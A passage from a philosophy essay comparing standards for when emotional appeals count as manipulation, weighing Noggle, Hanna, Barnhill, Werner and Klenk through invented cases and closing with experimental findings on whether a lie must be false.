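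The evidence standard also has to specify whose evidence counts. The target's evidence isn't enough. Iago provides most of Othello's evidence, so on that evidence alone Othello's jealousy may well be reasonable, and Iago's appeal would not count as manipulative. The evidence has to include what Iago knew about the handkerchief and didn't tell him. Likewise, Ruth's neighbours have only her word and a photograph, while the letter is in her kitchen. A workable version of the standard would count whatever evidence the influencer had or could easily have got.

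That brings the evidence standard closer to the influencer, but it still doesn't go by her opinion. The two can differ if Ruth misreads the letter. In each case below, she sincerely believes there is dangerous lead in the water and uses the photograph to frighten people.

| What happened | Influencer's standard | Evidence standard | Standard of actual fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter reports lead, and there is lead | not manipulative | not manipulative | not manipulative |
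| The letter reports lead because of a mix-up, and the water is clean | not manipulative | not manipulative | manipulative |
| The letter clears the water, Ruth misreads it, and the water is clean | not manipulative | manipulative | manipulative |

If Blatter is right that fittingness is an idealised form of warrant, the second and third standards differ only in how much evidence they take into account. That difference still separates them in the case of the mix-up. A neighbour deciding whether to buy bottled water needs the facts, and last month's letter helps her only as a guide to them.

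### Barnhill's mixed position

Barnhill draws on both standards. Her 2012 draft includes the influencer's view in the definition, requiring that the target fall short of "(the manipulator's) ideals". When she applies the definition to the holiday story, she adds the assumption that Mike himself thinks Janice's guilt is excessive.

She treats sad films differently. Critics often disagree about whether a film is manipulative, and she explains this as a disagreement about whether its viewers end up sadder than its events deserve. She doesn't ask what the director thought the events deserved, and neither do most people who complain about a manipulative film, since they rarely know. Her examples therefore support both standards, which fits her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, that people use the word inconsistently on this question. Her 2014 definition, as the encyclopedia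 quotes it, refers only to "ideals for belief, desire, or emotion". It no longer mentions the manipulator's ideals or includes the word "intentionally". It is unclear how significant these changes are. She may simply have shortened the phrase, since Werner, working from the published version, still takes her to be adding an objective element to the influencer's standard.

Barnhill's objective element is the target's self-interest, which she reaches through invented stories about George W. Bush and his advisers. In one, Karl Rove tells Bush that making decisions that look tough, such as invading Iraq, will get him re-elected. Rove regards this motive as excessively self-interested, so he makes Bush fall short of Rove's own ideals, but to Barnhill this looks like advice, not manipulation. She first tries adding that manipulation must lead the target to act against their best interests. But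 a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine is manipulating him, and it does him good. So Barnhill requires only that the target fall short in ways *typically* not in their self-interest. In a last story, Rove secretly works for Bush's opponent and stirs up a competitive streak that usually serves Bush well but will now put voters off. To cover this case, she adds ways of falling short that are likely to be against the target's interest in the present context.

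This condition can lead to a different result from fit. In another of the stories, Bush, a Yale graduate, feels intense malice towards Princeton graduates, and a loyal Rove motivates him by mentioning that his likely opponent went to Princeton. Having gone to Princeton is no reason for malice, so if the reminder inflames Bush's malice, Rove moves him away from what fits. Barnhill thinks the appeal isn't manipulative if the malice is cool and under control, because such malice is likely to serve Bush's interests, but is manipulative if the malice is hot and not fully under his control.

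So on her account, an appeal to an unfitting emotion can avoid being manipulative if the emotion is useful. She may be right about how people use the word. But someone judging an appeal learns more by asking separately whether the emotion fits and whether it serves the target, because a single verdict would not show which test the appeal failed. Werner adds that mixed accounts must also say what self-interest is and explain why this particular combination of subjective and objective conditions makes moral sense.

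### Whether emotions have objective standards

Noggle doubted that emotions have objective standards because reasonable people disagree about what a situation calls for. Werner thinks this still counts against Hanna.

Some of the disagreement is about ordinary facts. If one friend thinks Mary was at a party and another thinks she was at the hospital, they will disagree about whether Peter should be angry, and a phone call may settle it. So before concluding that there is no answer, it makes sense to ask what the friends would say if they agreed on what happened.

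Some disagreement will remain after the phone call, usually within limits. People who know everything about the pear tree may still differ over whether Jones should be at 4 or at 6, but hardly any of them will defend a 10. A defender of actual fit can therefore treat the right level as a range, withhold judgment on appeals that leave Jones inside it, and call appeals manipulative if they push him well outside it. Noggle also observes, correctly, that nobody has an algorithm for deciding what is relevant or appropriate. But people judge many things without one, and Smith doesn't have one either when he forms the opinion that Noggle's standard relies on.

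The doubt also doesn't affect all emotions equally. Werner claims only that some of the relevant attitudes may lack objective standards, and he reads Noggle as open to the idea that some standards are objective and others not. A laboratory can test whether the water is dangerous, but whether a remark deserved shame or mild embarrassment may depend on values that people don't share.

A standard that uses a range doesn't settle whether moving someone within that range is manipulative, whereas Noggle's can. If Smith thinks 4 is exactly right and tries to get Jones from 4 to 6, he acts manipulatively by Noggle's standard, even if both levels are reasonable. That precision may not be an advantage. The arguments about sad films suggest that when people can't agree how much sadness is right, they can't agree whether the film is manipulative. We would expect this if the ordinary use of "manipulative"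 depends on actual fit, at least when we talk about films.

### When both sides sincerely agree

Werner also objects to Hanna that, by an objective standard, someone can manipulate a person by moving her towards a state that both of them sincerely believe to be ideal, perhaps after serious reflection. He finds this counter-intuitive.

Suppose two sisters, Agnes and Clara, belong to a strict church, and Clara has broken a fast because she was ill. After weeks of talking it over, they agree that she should be deeply ashamed, and Clara asks Agnes to help her feel that way. Agnes speaks to her so sternly that she does. If illness is a full excuse, the shame doesn't fit, and Agnes counts as having manipulated Clara, even though Clara asked for her help.

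Hanna's definition softens the result a little, because weeks of discussion are a rational means of influence and only the stern talk could count as manipulation. The evidence standard would help if the sisters had reasoned carefully from a false report, such as a forged letter from the priest. It doesn't help here, since they have all the facts and disagree with an outsider who thinks illness is an excuse. The better reply is that reasonable people differ on how seriously to take a fast. If the sisters' view falls within that range, we can't fault Agnes by the standard of actual fit.

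Agreement matters less when the shared view is plainly wrong. If both sisters believed that Clara should feel guilty for provoking a husband who hits her, few people would think their agreement made the guilt fitting. It would still sound harsh to call Agnes a manipulator, but not to say that her talk made it harder for Clara to see what was happening to her.

### Manipulating without any way of knowing

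By the standard of actual fit, Ruth manipulates her neighbours when the laboratory mixes up the samples, even though she does everything one could ask of her. Noggle thinks it makes little sense to forbid something that people can't tell they are doing. Hanna replies that manipulation needn't involve culpability, and Werner reports that Kate Manne is at least sympathetic to that idea. On this view, calling Ruth's appeal manipulative describes what it did to her neighbours, and whether she deserves blame is a separate question. The same goes for a sincere racist who spreads racial fear, a kind of case Hanna approaches through the example of a racist political candidate.

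But people rarely use the word so neutrally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that saying someone manipulated another person is commonly taken as moral criticism. Ruth would feel accused, and telling her that no accusation was intended might not help much. Hanna's defenders could compare manipulating someone with hurting her feelings. That phrase suggests fault, but we also accept "I hurt her feelings, and I couldn't have known". Whether "manipulated" can work the same way is partly a matter of taste. Anyone who finds this use too strained can adopt the evidence standard, by which Ruth did not manipulate anybody.

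Hanna's definition also includes something Ruth can know, because it requires her to use non-rational means intentionally. If she had only read out the laboratory's figure, she would have misinformed her neighbours without manipulating them. The photograph exposes her to the charge of manipulation, and she knew she was using it to frighten people. This reply works only if showing the photograph is a non-rational means, which is open to dispute. The encyclopedia discusses a broader definition of reason on which appeals to emotion could count as rational persuasion, and the photograph might then be a rational means. If all emotional appeals are non-rational, anyone who arouses an emotion risks manipulating people by accident. Ruth could avoid that risk by not showing the photograph, but if the lead is real, some of her neighbours may then go on drinking the water.

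## Sincere influencers who arouse the wrong emotion

Ruth checked her facts but was unlucky. The sincere people philosophers argue about are mostly harder to sympathise with, and many never tried to find out whether they were right.

Noggle's own example is a racist who believes that members of another group are dangerous and tries to make a listener fear them. By the influencer's standard he isn't acting manipulatively, because he is trying to give her the fear he thinks she ought to have. Noggle accepts this result. By the standard of actual fit he is, because the people he warns her about are harmless. By the evidence standard he will nearly always count as manipulative too, since he could easily have found out that they are harmless.

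Werner grants that this racist may care about his listener, whom he sees as one of his own. Werner thinks we may still find it counter-intuitive not to call him manipulative, and refers readers to Hanna's example of a racist political candidate. A campaign makes the oddity easier to see. Suppose two candidates give the same speech, and each leaves his audience afraid of the families who have moved onto a housing estate. One candidate believes every word, while the other privately thinks it is rubbish. If the influencer's own judgment is the standard, only the second has acted manipulatively, though both audiences are left with the same groundless fear.

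The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested another counterexample to Noggle, the sincere advertiser. Noggle's list of typical manipulations includes an advertiser who, without telling an outright lie, tries to create the impression that a car will make its owner young, vigorous and sexy. Brock's advertiser also uses non-rational persuasion, but he believes in what he is selling. Noggle replies that the advertiser's sincerity keeps him from being manipulative, just as an eccentric who believes the earth is flat isn't lying when he preaches it. By the standard of actual fit, it matters only whether the car merits the excitement. Noggle also jokes that there may be no sincere advertisers. The joke reflects a real difficulty, because someone whose salary depends on believing in a product has a good reason not to look into it.

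Noggle takes the same view of sulking children. Some children, and some adults, really believe that their disappointments should matter more to everyone than other people's. A child like this who sulks for attention thinks people owe it to her, so by Noggle's standard she isn't acting manipulatively. By the standard of actual fit, she is manipulative if her sulk makes her parents feel guiltier than they should about, say, a cancelled trip to the swimming pool.

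The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem about children too young to have the complicated intentions that some theories require. According to the entry, it would be counter-intuitive for a theory to imply that such children can't act manipulatively. Noggle's definition implies this about any child who can't yet form a view about what her parents ought to feel.

### Noggle's reply

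Noggle replies that someone who isn't manipulative can still be doing something wrong. He thinks some beliefs, including racist ones, are so indefensible and pernicious that merely holding them can be highly immoral. The sincere candidate may therefore be worse than the one who only pretends to hold such beliefs. Someone can also give sincere advice in a wrong way, by being pushy or cruel or by not respecting the other person's right to ignore her. Noggle thinks manipulation is one vice among several and that each calls for its own response. Racism calls for refutation and education, and selfishness calls for attempts to draw out altruism and sympathy.

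The point about responses has some practical importance. If an opponent accuses the sincere candidate of manipulating his audience, the candidate can truthfully answer that he meant every word. The argument then turns to his motives, when it should be about whether the families on the estate are dangerous. Similarly, a parent who tells a sulking child to stop manipulating people may be teaching the wrong lesson if the child needs to learn that other people's disappointments matter too.

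But the reply works only if the influencer has another vice, and sometimes there isn't an obvious one. In her draft, Barnhill assumed that Mike thought Janice's guilt about her holiday was excessive. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, quotes a later version in which Janice is going to New York and Mike thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents so much. Barnhill and Klenk both count this as manipulation too. By Noggle's standard it can't be, because Mike is trying to make Janice feel what he thinks she should. He isn't a racist, and he may not be especially selfish. He is an anxious father with an exaggerated idea of what daughters owe their parents, and it seems natural to say that he wronged Janice by manipulating her.

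### The principal, Maria and Egon

Werner presses the point with the example of a racist school principal. One of his students belongs to a group oppressed for generations, and he considers her inferior. He talks to her in an elaborately condescending way to give her a "healthy dose" of fear, which he thinks will remind her of her proper place. Because he sincerely believes she ought to feel this fear, he isn't acting manipulatively by the influencer's standard. Werner notes that he would be if he thought his own condescension was a bad reason for her to be afraid. But he may never have considered that, or he may regard his arrogance as an authentic expression of his group's superiority and so as an excellent reason.

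Werner then supposes that the principal also wants to stop the student from thinking clearly. On Hanna's definition, this is a paradigm case of manipulation. But the principal may think it ideal for her to obey without thinking, and then Noggle's standard still doesn't count this as manipulation. If we judge by actual fit, the verdict depends on which part of her reaction we look at. Some fear may fit very well, since he despises her and has so much power over her. Awe at his superiority doesn't fit, and neither does any feeling that she belongs beneath him.

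Werner's most extreme character is Egon, who thinks nothing is valuable except the satisfaction of his own desires. He resembles Barnhill's narcissist Maria, except that she has no opinion about what is ideal for other people, while he firmly believes their beliefs, desires and emotions should be whatever suits him best at the time. He lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers their ideal condition. Werner concludes that, on Noggle's account, Egon can never manipulate anyone as long as he is using them for his own ends.

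Werner concludes from this that the more self-centred or careless someone's view of other people is, the less likely Noggle's account is to count him as manipulative. We would expect the reverse, because self-absorption and lack of empathy seem typical of manipulators. One of Werner's reviewers added that psychologists routinely describe people with traits like Egon's as manipulative.

Egon may be less of a problem than Werner thinks. Suppose he frightens his neighbour with made-up stories about a burglar so that he can buy her house cheaply. He thinks it ideal for her to be afraid, but only because her fear will get him the house. Fear fits only if there is danger, and Egon knows there isn't any. If the question is whether he thinks her fear *fits*, not whether he approves of it, he fails the influencer's standard like any other liar. This reading seems fair to Noggle if Werner is right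 that Noggle's doubts were about applying shared norms, not about the norms themselves.

Werner makes a similar point about the principal. If a book calls itself a biography of David Hume but describes the life of Aretha Franklin, at some point we would stop accepting that it is about Hume. In the same way, the principal's beliefs about what is good for his student may really be about his own wish for power. Werner thinks this is a problem for Noggle, because we can't tell whether a belief is really about the student's good without deciding what is good for her. Fittingness largely avoids this problem too, since we can find out whether Egon believes there is a burglar without deciding what is good for his neighbour.

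Maria is similar. If she made up the burglar, she knows there is nothing to fear. She is hard to classify only when she passes on a rumour without knowing or caring whether it is true.

The problem remains serious with people much more ordinary than Egon. Suppose two husbands don't like their wives going out with friends. The first suspects that he is being unfair, but he still acts wounded until his wife feels guilty and stays at home. The second does the same, but he has never doubted that a wife who goes out without her husband is betraying him. He sincerely believes that her guilt is fitting, so by the influencer's standard only the first husband is manipulative. Noggle can say that the second husband is selfish, perhaps worse than manipulative, but it's strange that he escapes the charge of manipulation because he has never questioned himself. Werner cites Kant's remarks on the "impurity"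 of the human heart to make the point that most people judge other people's good with some bias in their own favour, a bias that Egon has in an extreme form.

### When ignorance is no excuse

One way to deal with the second husband is to ask whether he should have known better. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for it. Noggle describes the racist's view as "culpably false", but under his definition any sincere influence is non-manipulative, however the influencer came by her beliefs.

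Ruth's case can show how a mistake becomes culpable. Suppose she never had the water tested and only heard about the lead from a man at the bus stop. She believes him and goes round the street with her photograph that evening. Her fear for her neighbours is just as sincere, but she was about to frighten thirty households and could easily have had the water tested first. Or suppose she considered a test but decided against it, because a clean result would spoil the campaign against the water company that she has come to enjoy. She may still believe in the lead, but she has avoided the one thing likely to change her mind.

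The later versions are worse because Ruth could easily have checked, much depended on her being right, and in the last version she had a motive for not finding out. An observer can investigate all of this without deciding whether she was sincere.

Mistakes about values are harder to assess, because Mike can't run a test to find out how much guilt a holiday merits. But he can ask Janice why she doesn't think she is doing anything wrong, and he can ask other parents what they would expect. Someone who grew up among racists may have heard few objections to racism, which is some excuse. But many of his beliefs about his neighbours concern ordinary facts, such as who has committed which crimes, and he can look those up.

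Werner considers two ways of excusing people like Egon. The first is that someone so disturbed isn't a responsible agent. Werner replies that people in milder cases seem responsible enough. The second is that someone who doesn't realise he is leading others astray lacks a guilty mind. Werner suggests two answers. One could deny that manipulation requires a guilty mind, as Hanna does. Or one could say that people have some responsibility for overcoming their own biases, and that failing to make the effort is part of what makes a person manipulative. For the second answer he cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who finds a kind of arrogance in manipulative people. They treat other people's decisions as their own to make, and when they manipulate someone for her own good, they presume to know her needs better than she does.

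### Baron's recklessness and Joan's gifts

On Baron's fuller view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, you can manipulate someone without intending to lead her astray. It's enough to aim at getting her to do what you want and to be reckless about how you do it. Baron adds that the manipulator needn't be aware of that aim.

This changes the verdict on Mike. He wants Janice to cancel her holiday, and he says whatever will make her cancel, without considering how a whole weekend of it affects her judgment. He is reckless about his method, so his sincere belief that she ought to feel guilty doesn't excuse him. The same is true of the second husband. Ruth, who trusted the laboratory, doesn't seem reckless, unless she chose a photograph so shocking that nobody could have listened to her figures after seeing it.

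Kate Manne goes further than Baron with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't pay her enough attention. As the encyclopedia summarises it, Manne tells the story so that it seems plausible both that Joan is trying to make her relatives feel guilty and that she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne later suggests that people can act manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

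Joan could fall outside Noggle's definition for two reasons. He requires an attempt, and a defender could deny that Joan is attempting anything but generosity. Even if an unconscious aim counts as an attempt, Joan may well think that her relatives *should* feel guilty, since she believes they neglect her. If we judge by actual fit, it matters whether they really do neglect her. If they have ignored her for years, some guilt fits, and her presents may even help them see that.

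Whether one finds Joan manipulative probably depends on how much weight one gives to her method. If she told her relatives that she was lonely, they could agree, apologise, or explain that they had been ill. When she gives them a diamond bracelet instead, they have nothing to discuss, only a present they can't match. According to the encyclopedia, anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates. That position is consistent, but it means people can avoid being manipulative by not examining their own motives.

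### Klenk's objections to Noggle

Klenk thinks manipulation consists entirely of carelessness. He argues for this in *Interpersonal Manipulation* by describing three kinds of influence that he thinks Noggle's definition misses. In each, the influencer needn't want anyone to have a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

In one case of pressure, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. In another, Taylor hates drinking but moves into a fraternity house because it is cheap. Everyone there drinks heavily, and he feels he must join in to keep his place. Klenk can't identify a norm for belief, desire or emotion that anyone is trying to make Carola or Taylor violate.

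Taylor's story is the weaker of the two, because nobody in it does anything to him. Mark's threat is a real difficulty. Noggle could argue that Mark wants his pride in his cooking to weigh more with Carola than it should, as Hansel did when he sulked about the restaurant. But if Mark means what he says, Carola has good reason to be afraid and to eat. Her fear fits, and Mark thinks it does, so he passes both the influencer's standard and the standard of actual fit. In a 2025 book that the encyclopedia discusses, Noggle treats manipulative pressure as getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is a different kind of mistake. That may explain Taylor's drinking but not Carola's eating, since eating may be the best thing she can do.

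In **hijacking**, the influencer relies on people responding as they should. Klenk's examples are the politician who enrages his opponents with sexist remarks and another who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. He considers saying that her voters violate a norm against acting on insincere influence, but rejects this as close to circular, because it amounts to a norm against letting oneself be manipulated.

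The second case may have a simpler answer. Voters presumably expect her to do what she argues for. If she knows she won't, she is trying to give them a false belief, which Noggle's definition covers. If she will, it's not clear that they have anything to complain about.

**Paternalism.** Klenk thinks the cafeteria manager who nudges pupils towards healthy food is arguably manipulating them. The manager wants the pupils to eat salad, and their choosing it for poor reasons would only be a side effect, so he isn't trying to make them violate any norm. The example persuades only those who already think he is manipulating the pupils, and Hanna doesn't think he is.

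Mark's threat does the most damage of the three, and it counts against actual fit as much as against Noggle.

### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk's own definition, in *(Online) manipulation*, is of acting manipulatively, and he leaves open what it is to be manipulated. On this definition, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- She aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
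- She disregards whether the method reveals to the target whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A method reveals reasons if it helps the target see and respond to them. Klenk allows pictures, insinuations and displays of emotion as well as arguments, so Ruth can use her photograph if she wants it to show her neighbours what lead does. He also says that the influencer needn't be conscious of her disregard, as long as she would have used the method even if it had shown the target nothing. Nor does she need to care about the target's welfare to avoid manipulating the target. Someone who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating the people who read it, even if he cares nothing for them.

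Mark and Maria are now easy to classify. Mark threatened Carola because threats work, not because a threat would help her see any reason she already had for eating his food. Maria can disregard what she is showing people without having an opinion about what is ideal for anyone.

Under the care standard, which applies the same idea to emotional appeals, the test is whether the influencer took care that the appeal gave the target good grounds for the emotion. This is slightly more demanding than Klenk's definition, because someone can care about a thing without taking much care over it. Klenk calls his manipulators negligent, meaning that they don't care, but in everyday speech a negligent driver may care very much about pedestrians and not have checked his brakes. The racist who sincerely wants to alert his listener to a danger, and picks the stories that seem to him to show it, does care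 whether he is revealing reasons. He therefore isn't manipulating her by Klenk's definition or by Noggle's. By the care standard he may be, because he hasn't checked whether the stories are true or typical.

Taking care over the method also requires some care over the facts. To make sure that her photograph shows the neighbours a reason to be afraid, Ruth has to find out whether there is lead in the water. But she only has to do what one could reasonably expect, and a laboratory test is enough. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds the condition that the method must actually reveal reasons. If we read this condition literally, and reasons depend on the facts, Ruth would be manipulative because of the laboratory's mistake. *(Online) manipulation* leaves this condition out of its definition, which is better if the purpose is to separate careless people from unlucky ones.

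For most of the sincere influencers, the care standard gives no single verdict. It depends on how they went about it.

| Influencer | Takes care if | Doesn't take care if |
|---|---|---|
| Racist candidate | he looks up who has committed crimes on the estate and is ready to drop the speech | he repeats any story that frightens people |
| Advertiser | he has tried the car and shows what he found exciting about it | he would make the same advertisement for any car |
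| Sulking child | she wants her parents to see how disappointed she is, and stops when they have | she keeps it up until she gets her way |
| Mike | he tells Janice how worried her parents are and why | he says it all weekend until she cancels |

A candidate who fits the first description may not stay racist for long. The exception is a fanatic who looks things up but believes only what suits him, and in his case we need to ask how he treats evidence against his view.

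### Whether the account covers too much or too little

Klenk's definition excludes some thoughtless behavior. A man who tells a gloomy story at a party and makes another guest anxious doesn't meet the first condition, because he wasn't trying to make anyone anxious. But the definition includes many kind acts. Suppose you play cheerful music to lift a friend's mood after a bad day. You aim to change how she feels, and you would have played it whether or not it showed her any reason to be cheerful, so by Klenk's definition you have acted manipulatively. The same may be true of someone who dresses up for a date, though according to the encyclopedia it would be odd to call that manipulation.

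Barnhill counts it as manipulation to bake cookies before people view your house so that the smell will make them more inclined to buy it, but she doesn't count it as manipulation when a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window. This may be because the smell gives passers-by information about what the bakery sells but gives buyers none about the house. Klenk's test, however, depends on whether the baker would have used the smell even if it had been uninformative, and a baker who needs customers probably would have.

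Klenk accepts that his definition covers very many sales and much of what parents do with small children. He doesn't consider this a problem, because he doesn't think "manipulation" should be a term of criticism. For him, whether a manipulative act is wrong is a separate question that depends on the context. This is consistent, but it makes the word less useful for deciding whether a complaint about an emotional appeal is justified. The care standard can avoid this difficulty by expecting more care when a mistake would matter more. Cheering up a friend with music carries almost no risk and requires no investigation first, but frightening the residents of a street or shaming a daughter calls for more care.

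The opposite worry is that "careless" is the wrong word for Iago. He plans every detail, and he chooses the handkerchief because it will look like a reason for jealousy. Klenk compares manipulators with bullshitters, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as people who don't care whether what they say is true. The comparison strengthens the worry, because a liar does care about the truth and tries to hide it. If all manipulators were like bullshitters, a careful deceiver wouldn't count as a manipulator.

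The definition does cover Iago if we read "disregards" broadly. He would have used the handkerchief even though it revealed no reason to Othello. Klenk explains the condition as the lack of an intention to reveal reasons, and Iago lacks that intention because he intends to hide them. But this puts him in the same category as a salesman who says whatever comes into his head, so we need another way to say that Iago is worse. We can do this well by asking, as Noggle does, what the influencer believed. It seems best to keep that question alongside the care standard, as a way of telling how serious a case is.

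Noggle's worry about people who can't tell that they are acting manipulatively applies to Joan. But it isn't very difficult for her to ask herself whether she would still send the bracelet if she knew that her relatives would thank her and feel perfectly comfortable. Others can look for evidence too, such as whether an influencer repeats an appeal after the target has understood it, as Mike does. He may have had a reason to tell Janice once that her parents were worried, but she learned nothing from hearing it again.

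### What to ask about a sincere influencer

When an influencer says that she meant every word, a judge should first find out whether she thought the emotion fitted the target's situation, and whether she thought it fitted at the strength she was trying to arouse. Someone who sincerely believes that a danger exists may still know that she is exaggerating it. It also isn't enough that she thought the emotion was a good thing. Egon thinks his neighbour's fear is excellent, and a campaigner may sincerely believe that public anger is useful.

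If she did think so, the judge should next ask what her grounds were, including what she had read or seen, what she could have checked in the time she had, and whether she stood to gain from being right. She might be as convinced by a remark at a bus stop as by a laboratory test result. The judge should also ask why she chose this way of arousing the emotion, and whether it showed the target anything relevant to whether to feel it.

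It also matters what an influencer would have done on learning that she was wrong. Sometimes she does learn, and we can see. Suppose the laboratory writes to Ruth a week later to say that it mixed up the samples. If she goes back to every house the same evening, it's hard to accuse her of anything worse than bad luck. If she keeps quiet because the neighbours have just agreed to march on the water company, she is keeping alive a fear that she knows to be groundless, and from then on she is acting manipulatively even by Noggle's standard.

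If she never found out, the judge has to rely on smaller signs, such as how she reacted to disagreement. A neighbour may have told her on the doorstep that he had tested his own water and found nothing. She could have asked to see the result or just held up the photograph again.

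## Cynical influencers who turn out to be right

Once the laboratory has written to Ruth, she knows her neighbours have nothing to fear, and she keeps quiet. Another influencer might be just as sure that a fear is groundless but be wrong.

Leon is standing for the town council and needs an issue, so he picks the factory upriver. He has read an inspection report that clears it, and he thinks people who worry about the place are fools. Still, he goes door to door with a photograph of river foam that he knows comes from rotting leaves. He mentions a boy who has been ill, although he knows the boy caught something at school. He never says the factory is to blame. By election day the town is frightened, and Leon wins his seat. But the inspectors took their samples from the wrong pipe, and the factory has been leaking solvent into the drinking water for years.

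By the influencer's standard, Leon acts manipulatively, because he thinks the factory merits no fear and tries to create a great deal of it. Noggle, writing as the influencer, says explicitly that he acts manipulatively if he tries to make you fall short of what he thinks is ideal, "even if I am wrong". He puts all actions meant to lead someone astray into one moral kind, wherever the right path really lies. Leon and Iago therefore do the same sort of thing, and the only difference is that a pipe Leon knew nothing about makes the fear he creates fitting.

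Judged by actual fit, Leon's appeal isn't manipulative, because the water is dangerous. His neighbours were too calm before he knocked on their doors, and now they are about as frightened as they should be. (If he has frightened them into abandoning their homes over a trace of solvent, the excess fear counts against him even by this standard.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this verdict a little support. It lists the guilt trip among tactics that people call manipulation, but adds that perhaps it isn't manipulative to make someone feel guilty about wanting to do something seriously immoral. However, the example doesn't specify whether the person inducing the guilt believes the act is immoral. Most readers will imagine that he does, in which case he isn't manipulative by either standard.

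Leon's case is also a problem for Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is wrong. Noggle says it is wrong to lead people away from the ideals because these are "in fact ideal", so anyone who leaves them really has gone astray. Leon's neighbours don't seem to have gone astray. Noggle can still appeal to the rest of his explanation, that a manipulator tries to thwart another person's efforts to get her beliefs, desires and emotions right, and so treats her as less than a person. Someone can try to do that and fail. Leon tried to frighten his neighbours for no good reason, and he deserves no credit for the fact that they had something to fear. This explains what is wrong with Leon's conduct, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with his neighbours' fear.

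An influencer's judgment and actual fit can also differ over what deserves attention. Noggle describes two people competing for the affection of a third. At dinner, one mentions a new finding in his rival's field, knowing that the rival will brood on it all evening and annoy the person they are courting. The rival may be grateful for the news. Noggle still thinks the speaker acts manipulatively, because he means to distract his rival from what he himself thinks matters that evening. But if the finding is important enough and the courtship hopeless enough, the rival is right to let his mind wander, and the speaker has accidentally helped him.

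### Kindness the influencer disapproves of

Leon at least seems like a manipulator. Werner describes people who meet the influencer's standard for manipulation but don't seem manipulative at all, and he regards them as the strongest evidence that the standard conflicts with our intuitions.

Werner returns to Egon, who thinks other people should feel whatever suits him. In this version, Egon sometimes gives way to a social rule he doesn't endorse, or to sympathy he can't suppress, and treats someone honestly or kindly. He is painfully aware that this doesn't serve his goals, and he is convinced that he is leading the other person away from her ideal condition. The racist principal still believes it would be good for his student to remain uneducated, but one day professional habit makes him more helpful, appreciative and informative than he thinks appropriate. Werner says both men manipulate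 by the influencer's standard, but he thinks calling this manipulation may stretch the word too far.

Noggle can deal with Egon fairly easily, at least where emotions are concerned. Suppose Egon has frightened his neighbour with the made-up burglar and then, seeing her shake, blurts out that there isn't one. He regrets her relief, since it means losing the chance to buy a house cheaply. But he knows she is safe, so he has moved her towards an emotion he believes is fitting. Most of Egon's lapses into honesty will turn out the same way, since being honest means telling people what you believe the facts are.

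The principal is a harder case because he really does think his student's feelings don't fit. Perhaps he goes through her essay with her, shows her which paragraph works and why, and she leaves the room proud of it. He believes someone like her has nothing to be proud of. Her pride fits, though he thinks it doesn't, so he is in the same position as Leon even though he hasn't schemed.

One could reply that the principal wasn't trying to make her proud. He was discussing an essay, and her pride was a side effect, as Jones's rage was when Smith merely told him the bad news about the tree. This reply works if the principal was only explaining things, but not if his professional habits include encouraging people, as a good teacher's do, because then he praises the paragraph so that she will take heart. Noggle could also insist that the principal's intention isn't conniving. But his definition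 doesn't test for that separately, and the principal can meet the definition simply because his habits are better than his principles.

The principal seems to differ from Leon in how he produced the feeling. He showed the student what was good about her essay, and he would have had nothing to show her if it had been bad. Leon would have used the photograph whether the factory was clean or filthy. The care standard reflects this difference. The principal took the care his profession had taught him, even if he thought it was wasted on her.

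### Lies that turn out to be true

Noggle's verdict on people like Leon relies on his parallel with lying, particularly the premise that a lie can turn out to be true. Several researchers have run experiments to test whether ordinary speakers agree with that premise.

In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri (2015) describe federal agents asking a man called Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house. To protect her, he says she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. Of the 83 Americans who read this version, 78.3% judged that he lied. Another 87 read a version in which Jacob honestly but wrongly says that Mary is at her brother's house, and only 8% judged that he lied. A replication with 149 people rating their agreement on a seven-point scale produced the same pattern. These results favour Noggle's view that the influencer's own judgment sets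 the standard.

The experimenters suspected, however, that people had answered yes because it seemed *to Jacob* that he was lying, or because they disapproved of him. They therefore gave 167 new participants a choice of four descriptions. Of those who read that Jacob's statement was true, though he had meant it to be false, 88% said that he "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie". In another experiment, 80 people chose between saying that he actually lied and that he only thinks he lied. When his statement was false, 90% said he actually lied, but only 10% did when it was true. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

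Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) objected to the answer options. If lying depends only on what the speaker believes, nobody in Jacob's position can try to lie and fail, so people who think of lying that way have no natural option to choose. They may have picked "failed" to indicate that Jacob didn't manage to say anything false. When the researchers added to each option that his statement had turned out to be true, large majorities said he lied. They also tried the original format on a man who makes a promise and then breaks it. Most participants said he tried but failed to make a promise, although he obviously made one.

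Turri and Turri (2021) replied with five experiments in *Lying, Fast and Slow*. In one story, Karen's neighbour asks whether her children swam in his pool while he was away. She thinks they did but says they didn't. In one version her statement is true, and in another it is false. With 169 participants in all, the researchers compared a plain choice between "lied" and "didn't lie" with options that separated what Karen thinks from what she did. The answer format made a large difference when her statement was true but none when it was false, with 95% calling the false statement a lie in both formats.

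Researchers on the other side then tested the pool story again. They gave the separated options to about 300 people, 266 of whom chose the answer that Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie. Of those 266, 58% said yes when asked next whether that answer meant Karen lied. The researchers also gave 150 other people options that mentioned the truth of her statement. The table shows how often participants called a true statement a lie when the speaker believed it was false.

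| Story | Choice offered to participants | Called it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob, 2015 | yes or no to whether he lied, or to whether he told the truth | 78% |
| Jacob, 2015 | four descriptions, including that he tried to lie and succeeded, or tried and failed | 5% |
| Jacob, 2015 | he actually lied, or only thinks he lied | 10% |
| Jacob, 2016 | he actually lied *although* his statement was true, or only thinks he lied *because* it was true | 81% |
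| Karen, 2021 | she lied, or didn't lie | 67% |
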